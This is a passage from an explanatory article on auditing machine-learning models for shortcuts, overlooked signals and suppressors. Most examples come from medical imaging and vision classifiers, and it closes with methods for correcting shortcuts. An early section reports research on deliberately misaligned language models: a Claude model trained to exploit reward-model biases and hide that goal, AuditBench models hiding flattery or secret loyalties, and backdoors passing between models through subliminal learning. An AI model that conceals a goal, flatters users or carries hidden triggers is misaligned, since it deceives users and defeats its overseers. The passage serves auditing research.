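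A reward model that overvalues jargon has generalised wrongly from people's choices. The same bias gives a language model trained on its scores a badly specified objective, which rewards jargon. A bias towards flattery can start earlier, in the choices themselves, because people sometimes prefer flattering responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict which response people choose. A reward model could therefore predict people's choices perfectly and still encourage flattery.

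*Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting a single bias can strengthen others. If developers penalise length, the language model may gain reward through flattery or a confident tone instead. So removing one unexpected feature from a reward model does not ensure that its remaining features match people's intentions.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Some of the strongest evidence that internal features can reveal a wrong goal comes from a 2025 experiment, described by Anthropic, in which researchers deliberately misaligned a version of Claude. They trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, and it tended not to disclose this goal when asked directly.

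The researchers had given the model documents about a fictional study that listed such biases, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of these biases. The model began to act on others too, although it had never received a reward for doing so. For example, after writing a poem, it would add a rhyme about having written it.

Marks and colleagues, who trained the model, had four teams try to work out what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective.

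Researchers also found an internal feature that represented the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of them without that format. When the researchers suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would begin the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%.

Suggesting chocolate for a soup would by itself be weak evidence of misalignment, since it could be an isolated quirk. The internal feature connected several quirks to one cause. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which showed that the problem would spread to new situations. But the researchers who did this analysis already knew about the hidden goal, so they knew what to look for.

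For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test auditing methods on a larger scale. Each model had a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. A second language model, acting as an investigator, questioned each one and then guessed its hidden behaviour up to ten times. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that generated many varied texts for the model to continue.

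Tools for inspecting the models' internal activity were less useful. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features that people can try to interpret, made little difference for any group. One reason the tools didn't help more is that the investigator often failed to use good evidence or to distinguish it from noise.

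The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a relatively small model, so a stronger one might have made better use of the internal evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that results on implanted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can also acquire a trait from data in which people can see nothing relevant. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, investigated how it works. The experiment has four steps:

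1. Tell a language model, the "teacher", that it loves cats.
2. Have it write sequences of numbers, and remove anything that refers to cats.
3. Train a copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the teacher's responses.
4. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student becomes more likely to answer "cats", although its new training data contained only numbers.

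Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Write *h* for that activity, as a list of numbers, and *x* for a prompt. The direction is

*v* = E[*h*(cat instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*)],

where E is the average over prompts. Adding *v* to the activity of the original model makes it favour cats without any instruction. The same shift also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its own activity shifts in nearly the same direction, and it starts to favour cats too.

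Two interventions support this account. Removing *v* from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and reversing the shift in the trained student reduced its preference for cats by more than half.

The account also explains why the effect rarely passes between different models. They represent cats differently, so a direction that represents cats in one model may not represent anything in another. Some traits also don't transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the direction to one model did not change its preferences, and its students did not acquire the preference either. In these experiments, the effect also appeared only when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

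Another possible explanation is that the model links particular words with particular numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that raising the probability of "owl" in one model also raised that of "087", and that putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls. But Blank and colleagues cite later work in which traits still passed to the student when the training data excluded these linked numbers.

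The numbers resemble the altered photographs from which a network learned to recognise cats through patterns nobody could see. A developer could not tell from the number sequences, or from an attribution that highlighted some of them, that they conveyed a preference for cats. That preference is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that backdoors, hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour, can pass to a student model in the same way.

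The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, so knowing the teacher's trait is not always enough to predict the student's.

### How much an unexpected feature adds

Finding an unexpected feature is evidence of misalignment only if such features are more common in misaligned models than in others. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned in a way that matters. A close inspection finds an unexpected feature in 95% of these, but also in 80% of the rest, because well-behaved models often use odd methods too. These figures are invented. The probability that a model with an unexpected feature is misaligned is then

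(0.1 × 0.95)/(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 12%,

which is hardly more than the original 10%.

Now suppose the developers use the feature to design a test, as when researchers moved the coin. If 60% of misaligned models and 2% of the others fail the test, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, a failure raises the probability that the model is misaligned from 12% to about 80%. In this example, the feature is useful mainly because it suggests which test to run.

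*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on language models that can read images. It used GPT-4 to list things that often appear near an object, then tested whether these affected the models' answers. Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of pictures taken in unusual places, such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. Unlike a heatmap highlighting the road, these figures show how often the model goes wrong and in which direction. Warning the models about the misleading feature did not help much.

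An unexpected feature is much stronger evidence of misalignment when people object to the method itself. If a court has ruled out judging defendants by their faces, good evidence that a model does so is enough to show a mismatch, even without a case in which the model gives the wrong answer.

### Sensible explanations of misaligned models

An explanation can look sensible because it is unfaithful, as when Claude said it had carried the 1. Attributions can mislead in the same way. Langosco and colleagues made gradient heatmaps of the critic in CoinRun that highlighted the coin as well as the wall. Adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's output, but a developer who saw only the heatmaps might have concluded that the system had learned to value the coin.

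Even a faithful explanation can be falsely reassuring, because a model can use the right features while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in a maze with keys and chests, where it earned a reward only for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

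An explanation showing that this agent relied on the keys would have been correct and would have looked sensible, since the agent needs keys to open the chests. But it would not have shown that the agent treated keys as valuable in themselves. The researchers discovered this only by putting the agent in a maze where collecting keys was no longer almost the same task as opening chests.

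## How an auditor can tell the cases apart

An auditor who finds an unexpected feature needs tests like the maze with surplus keys, and usually several, because a shortcut, an overlooked signal and a suppressor can all pass the same test.

An invented example will help. Suppose a model predicts from a wrist X-ray whether an older patient will break a hip within five years. An attribution highlights a strip of soft tissue beside the bone, which radiologists consider irrelevant. The model might be using the strip's brightness for any of these reasons:

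- It is a shortcut. One clinic in the training data treats frailer patients, and its scanner changes how bright soft tissue looks.
- It is an overlooked signal. Wasting muscle changes the strip's brightness, and people with weak muscles fall more often.
- It is a suppressor. The strip reveals how strong the X-ray exposure was, which the model needs to know to judge the density of the bone.

### 1. Change the feature

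The auditor brightens and darkens the strip in many X-rays, does the same to a patch of equal size elsewhere, and compares how much the output changes. If only the edits to the strip affect the output, the model uses the strip's brightness. If the output also changes a lot after edits too faint to see, the model may be relying on a non-robust feature.

If changing a feature doesn't affect the model's answer, the attribution may be wrong, but the model may also have other features that lead to the same answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an aircraft classifier in which suppressing eight selected internal features one at a time did not change any predicted class, apparently because the evidence was spread over many features. The auditor should therefore change several features together before ruling one out.

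Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues automate this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). They start with a list of named concepts, such as "sea" or "boat", find the matching directions in a classifier's internal activity, and erase them in different combinations. They look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the answer, and for the smallest sets that preserve the answer when everything else is erased. A single image could have hundreds of these sets, but for most of the behaviours they studied, ten or fewer covered all the images.

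Some features are hard to change without changing others. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They suspected that several responded to how pink the skin looked, so they shifted the colour of 20,260 images by known amounts and changed nothing else. Making the images pinker shifted the output of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards "benign" and that of another, Scanoma, towards "malignant". The researchers could not test most of the other suspected features this way, because no tool could reliably add, say, an irregular pattern of pigment without altering something else.

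### 2. Measure what the feature predicts

Next, the auditor measures the strip's brightness directly in X-rays held back from training. The auditor then checks whether brightness alone predicts which patients later broke a hip, and whether adding it improves a simple model that already uses features radiologists accept, such as age and bone density.

| Predicts the label alone | Adds to accepted features | What this suggests |
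|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An overlooked signal or a shortcut |
| Yes | No | A stand-in for an accepted feature |
| No | Yes | A suppressor, or a feature that is informative only in combination |
| No | No | The model has learned noise, or the auditor has measured the wrong property |

A hospital's metal token would get "yes" in both columns, so an auditor cannot use data from the original clinics to tell an overlooked signal from a shortcut. A weak result can also mislead if the auditor's measurement captures only part of what the model uses. In the heart study, the slurred spike predicted poorly by itself, although the model that led researchers to it predicted well.

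### 3. Hide the part that should matter

The auditor then hides the bones and tests the model again. If it still does well, something outside the accepted region is enough for the prediction. That could equally be a real sign in the soft tissue or a trace of the scanner. If accuracy drops sharply, the model may need the bones, or it may fail because the altered images are so unusual.

A mask's outline can also give away the answer, and a rectangular mask can hide much of the picture. To avoid these problems, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for real photographs that contained a suspicious feature but not the object:

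1. Split a classifier's score for an ImageNet category, such as "hummingbird", into a sum of components. Each component reflects one way in which the training pictures of hummingbirds differ from one another.
2. For each of ten components, show a person the five training pictures in which it is strongest, along with an artificial picture generated to maximise it.
3. Mark the component if these consistently show something other than the category, such as a bird feeder.
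4. Search a collection of 9 million photographs for bird feeders without hummingbirds, and run several classifiers on them.

Neuhaus and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier because the artificial pictures are meaningful only with that kind of classifier. Checking all 1,000 categories took about 13 hours, and after a second person reviewed the results, 322 misleading features remained in 233 categories. Ordinary classifiers shared many of these features. They classified graffiti as freight cars and bird feeders as hummingbirds, in some cases even when a bee was on the feeder and "bee" was an available category. The standard test pictures would not expose the hummingbird error, because the feeders in them appear with hummingbirds.

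The researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features and measured how well classifiers ranked real pictures of the category above those photographs. A classifier that ignored the misleading feature should have an AUROC close to 1. Three ordinary classifiers trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories scored between 0.80 and 0.88, and classifiers also trained on larger collections scored between about 0.88 and 0.92. These figures exaggerate the everyday problem because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong.

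### 4. Test the model where equipment and habits differ

The auditor runs the model, without retraining it, at clinics that use other scanners and position patients differently. Data from the original source can be very misleading, as Delzer and Bender show in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained a network to find breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, selecting the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer from the other. The network correctly classified 99% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance, but only 55% of images when every combination of hospital and diagnosis was equally common.

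The auditor should also measure the strip's link with fractures at the new clinics. If the link disappears and the model's accuracy falls, the strip was probably a shortcut. If neither changes much, a shortcut is less likely, though every clinic might share the habit that produced the link. If the model stays accurate but the strip alone doesn't predict fractures, the strip may be a suppressor.

If accuracy falls but the link still holds, something other than the feature may be the cause. None of the five skin-cancer classifiers did well on photographs from Stanford's clinics, the only test collection known not to overlap with their training data. Their sensitivity to colour may not be the reason, since DeGrave and colleagues note that these photographs also included more varied skin tones and rarer diseases.

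### 5. Try a placebo outcome

A good placebo outcome is one that the feature would predict if it were a shortcut but not if it were a real signal. For the wrist model, the auditor might choose the patient's insurer, which differs between the clinics but should be unrelated to muscle. If the strip predicts the insurer, it probably contains information about the clinic. The heart study's placebo, cardiac arrests not caused by an arrhythmia, served the same purpose.

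This test depends on choosing the placebo outcome well. Richer patients might have both better insurance and stronger muscles, and then a real sign of muscle wasting would also predict the insurer. If there are only a few cases, a failure to predict the placebo outcome means little.

### 6. Check groups of patients and the labels

A model that makes more errors for older patients, or for patients of one race, may be using age or race as a shortcut. The errors may also have another cause, such as a disease that looks different in older people. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a way to investigate this. They trained many versions of a diagnostic model with a second task, predicting the patient's age, and used that task to vary how much information about age each version retained. If versions that retain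 more are consistently less fair, the information is contributing to the unfairness.

They tried this with 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each version, they measured how far off its age estimates were and how strongly its diagnostic errors depended on age. A negative correlation between the two means that versions with less information about age were fairer.

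| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Selected to widen the gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Selected to remove the gap | About 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The amount of information a version held about age was, by itself, a poor guide to how much its performance varied with age. Among versions that could estimate age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, but by 47% after training on the data with the wider gap. This supports the caution about networks that can recognise a patient's race or hospital.

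The same test suggested that information about race was making a model for detecting enlarged hearts less fair, and some versions of the model were fairer without being less accurate. A model for skin conditions missed acne more often in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between this gap and how much information about age the model encoded. The result was close, with a correlation of −0.18 for acne, compared with the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The test detects whether there is an effect but doesn't measure its size. Brown and colleagues also use "shortcut" more broadly than usual, to mean any use of a characteristic that makes a model less fair without making it much more accurate.

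Faulty labels can produce similar gaps. The auditor should have specialists relabel a sample by a better standard. The auditor should also ask whether the original labellers could see the feature, as judges could see defendants' faces. If the strip predicts the fractures that doctors recorded but not those that systematic scanning finds, the doctors may have looked harder for fractures in patients who seemed frail.

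### 7. Ask experts who do not know the answer

The auditor shows radiologists pairs of X-rays without revealing which one the model rated as riskier, and asks them to describe the differences. The radiologists then try to recognise those differences in new X-rays. If they can, the auditor has a feature to investigate. The test doesn't show whether that feature is relevant, since anyone can learn to spot a metal token, and a feature may be real even if the radiologists can't recognise it.

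DeGrave and colleagues used this approach for the skin-cancer classifiers. They trained a generator to make two altered versions of each image, one that a classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. Two dermatologists separately examined thousands of altered images in random order, without knowing which version the classifier would call malignant. In each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences.

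For every classifier, the most frequent difference was the lesion's darkness, which dermatologists also consider important. But the dermatologists also noticed differences in the surrounding skin, including its pinkness, hair, brown spots and texture. Some of these pushed different classifiers in opposite directions. Brown spots may be informative because they can reflect age or sun exposure, whereas pinkness probably came from lighting or camera settings. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heatmaps cannot capture such features well because they overlap in the image and differ in texture and tone.

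Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often, although other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with the experts was not a reliable sign of quality. The experts may also notice conspicuous differences more often than subtle ones that matter more to the classifier.

It takes less work to ask an AI model whether a concept is relevant. Canizales and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each concept was relevant to the classifier's task. Most explanations leaned towards relevant concepts, but a considerable share mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. One common explanation for recognising ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". They suspect that some of the oddities come from their method of translating a classifier's internal activity into words. A model given only the word "sausage" cannot tell such an error from a real signal, so its ratings measure how sensible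 an explanation sounds.

### 8. Ask whether anyone should use the feature

Even a feature that passes every other test may be wrong for a particular decision. The auditor needs to know what people will do with the prediction, whether the feature will be available before they decide, and whether past treatment has affected the outcome, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma. If the strip reflects muscle wasting, a hospital could reasonably use it to decide which patients to offer strength training. Many people would object if an insurer used it to raise premiums, even though the predictions would be equally accurate.

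Brown and colleagues give medical examples in which a model may be justified in using a personal characteristic. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, and a model that ignored skin tone might do worse overall. But relying on skin tone can lead to more missed melanomas in people with dark skin. More testing can measure that trade-off, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

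### From results to a diagnosis

| Pattern of results | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Changing the feature, alone or with others, does not affect the output | The explanation is unfaithful |
| The feature predicts the label at the original sites but not elsewhere, and the model's accuracy falls elsewhere | Shortcut |
| It predicts the label at varied sites, adds to accepted features and does not predict the placebo | Overlooked signal |
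| It does not predict the label alone but helps the model correct another feature | Suppressor |
| It predicts the label in new images, but changes too small to see can reverse it | Non-robust feature |
| It predicts the original label but not a better one | People at fault: the labels record their bias |
| It predicts correctly everywhere, but because of past treatment, or on grounds that people reject | Predictive, but should not decide |
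| It adds to the experts' standard even with better labels, but the model's errors rise at new sites or in one group | Both model and people at fault |
| Tests conflict, there are too few cases, or every available site has the same habits | Undecided |

The radiologists and the wrist model could both be wrong. The radiologists might be dismissing a real sign of muscle wasting, while the model might give that sign too much weight because one clinic's scanner exaggerated the difference.

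### How the starting odds affect the answer

Test results rarely identify the right diagnosis with certainty, so an auditor has to combine them with how likely each diagnosis was beforehand. Suppose the auditor initially thinks a feature like the strip has a 70% chance of being a shortcut, a 20% chance of being an overlooked signal and a 10% chance of being a suppressor (all figures are invented). The wrist model then keeps its accuracy at a new clinic, and the strip alone predicts fractures there.

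| | Shortcut | Overlooked signal | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before testing | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that accuracy would hold | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after this result | 23% | 52% | 26% |
| Chance that the strip alone would predict fractures | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability after both results | 18% | 80% | 2% |

To update the probabilities, the auditor multiplies each one by the chance of the result, then divides each product by their total. After the accuracy test, the products are 0.07, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to 0.31, so the probability of a shortcut is 0.07/0.31, or 23%. The 0.5 for a shortcut in the later test is fairly high because a shortcut that did not reduce accuracy at the new clinic may well exist there too.

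The accuracy test makes a shortcut much less likely, but the later test is needed to tell the other two diagnoses apart. If the strip alone had not predicted fractures, a suppressor would have become the most likely diagnosis, at 64%.

The same two results lead to different conclusions from different starting points:

| Starting odds (shortcut, overlooked signal, suppressor) | After both results |
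|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 6%, 92%, 2% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 18%, 80%, 2% |
| 90%, 7%, 3% | 45%, 54%, 1% |
| 95%, 3%, 2% | 67%, 32%, 1% |

Together, the results are about 15 times as likely if the model is using an overlooked signal as if it is using a shortcut (0.8 × 0.95 against 0.1 × 0.5). An auditor who beforehand thought a shortcut more than 15 times as likely as an overlooked signal should still think a shortcut more likely.

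The choice of clinic can matter as much as the starting odds. If the new clinic had the same scanners and the same mix of patients, accuracy might hold 80% of the time even if the model used a shortcut. The auditor would then learn nothing from seeing accuracy hold, and a starting probability of 70% for a shortcut would fall only to 64% after both tests, instead of 18%.

### Correcting a shortcut

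The diagnosis should come before the correction, because removing an overlooked signal or a suppressor can make a model worse, and giving up non-robust features usually costs accuracy on ordinary images. Once the auditor is confident that the feature is a shortcut, there are several ways to reduce the model's reliance on it. Delzer and Bender compared five:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group. A group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as smiling people in pictures with a faint watermark.
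- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that represents the shortcut, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network's answer flips, then asks a "teacher" whether the correct label has really changed. If it has not, for example because only the watermark became bolder, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

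They tested these methods on nine small datasets, most with 800 training images and eight in each of the rarest groups. The table shows the average accuracy across the four groups in five of the tests, where the methods that needed group labels were given correct labels.

| Task (misleading feature) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
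| Blond hair (sex) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer (hospital, strong link) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer (hospital, weaker link) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Stage of ovarian follicle (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD was best in six of the nine tests. But in the cancer test with the weaker link, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42% to 36%. The comparison may also favour CFKD, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, while DFR had to reuse training images that the network being corrected had often already memorised. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

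The other four methods need someone to label which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels by sorting heatmaps into groups, the technique that had revealed the caption on the horse pictures. In the smiling test, only 20% of the images this method placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. In the hair test, it tended to sort people by background colour instead of sex. Even with correct labels, the validation data often contained only two images from each rare group, so there was little basis for choosing a method's settings.

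The follicle test also shows how much a correction depends on the experts' standard. Growing follicles are larger on average, but specialists define the stage by the layers of cells, so Delzer and Bender treated size as misleading. If the experts' standard were mistaken, the same methods would enforce it just as effectively.

Neuhaus and colleagues corrected their ImageNet classifiers without retraining. Since a category's score is a sum of components, they subtracted any positive contribution from the components that people had marked:

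new score = old score − Σ max(component, 0).

For the classifier used to find the features, the correction raised the AUROC on the misleading photographs from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the additional errors were on pictures in which the object was barely visible, if at all, so the original classifier had been getting them right for the wrong reason. The correction also helped other classifiers, but much less, for example raising the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82.

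### Removing internal features that people call irrelevant

A method called SHIFT corrects a model by switching off the features that people judge irrelevant. Marks and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), using a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so the labels did not determine which of them the classifier was supposed to learn. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that affected the classifier's output, and inspected each one. They judged 55 irrelevant, such as features that promoted language associated with women, and switched them off.

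This removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. It worked as well as switching off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and finding those features required balanced data, which SHIFT does not need. People's judgements of relevance were very good in this case, but almost anyone can tell that "she" is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. Judging whether a strip of soft tissue is relevant is much harder, and if people mistook a real signal for a shortcut, SHIFT would remove it just as readily.

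Later tests mostly replaced the human judge. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model checked whether the selected features were interpretable. Removing those features made biased classifiers more accurate on two language models. Scores with and without the check were closely correlated (0.81), so the check may not have added much. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports success on the biographies with more specialised features, chosen by how strongly they contributed to predicting gender.

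*SAEBench* (2025) turned the task into a standard benchmark with the score

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before)/(best achievable accuracy − accuracy before).

If a biased classifier is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one would be right 90% of the time, and removal brings the biased one to 75%, the score is 0.5. Results on this benchmark depend on the language model and on how researchers trained the autoencoder. In *Aligned Training* (2026), a new training method did better than the standard one throughout on one language model, but slightly worse on another when few features were active at a time. The benchmark uses only two datasets, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

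These later tests measure how cleanly researchers can remove a feature they already know is unwanted. They provide little evidence about whether people can recognise unwanted features, which is the part of SHIFT that matters most when a feature is unexpected. Removal can also be incomplete, since *SHORTKIT-ML* cites evidence that bias can persist in a model's internal activity after developers remove a direction associated with it.

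### Penalising odd explanations

Developers can also train a model to have explanations that look right. In a method called Right for the Right Reasons, which Delzer and Bender describe, someone marks the parts of each input that ought not to matter, and training penalises the model for high attribution scores there. RR-ClArC applies the same idea to a direction in the model's internal activity. In simplified form, training minimises

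error + λ × (rate at which the output changes with the unwanted feature)²,

where a larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

The penalty can make the explanation look better without stopping the model from relying on the feature. Suppose the brightness of a caption is either 0 (no caption) or 1 in every training picture, and a model answers "horse" whenever the brightness is above 0.5. Changing the brightness slightly from 0 or 1 does not affect the answer, so the gradient is zero and so is the penalty. A gradient heatmap would not highlight the caption, but removing the caption would still change the answer.

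A model can also switch to a related feature that nobody marked, or represent the same feature in a new way. Delzer and Bender warn developers to retrain only the later layers after P-ClArC removes a direction. If developers retrain the earlier layers too, the network may learn to represent the shortcut in a different direction, which undoes the correction.

The penalty depends on accurate attribution, but Clark and colleagues found that common attribution methods can highlight a watermark that a network has not learned to use. A penalty based on those methods could lead developers to "correct" a sound model.

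The penalised attribution is therefore no longer good evidence about the model, because training has directly rewarded the model for making that attribution look right. A better check is to remove the whole feature and see whether the answer changes, and to score the model on groups in which the feature and the label disagree. When RR-ClArC had correct group labels, it raised average accuracy across such groups in eight of Delzer and Bender's nine tests, so a penalty can reduce real reliance. The gains ranged from 2 percentage points in one of the hair tests to 28 in a test with simple coloured squares.
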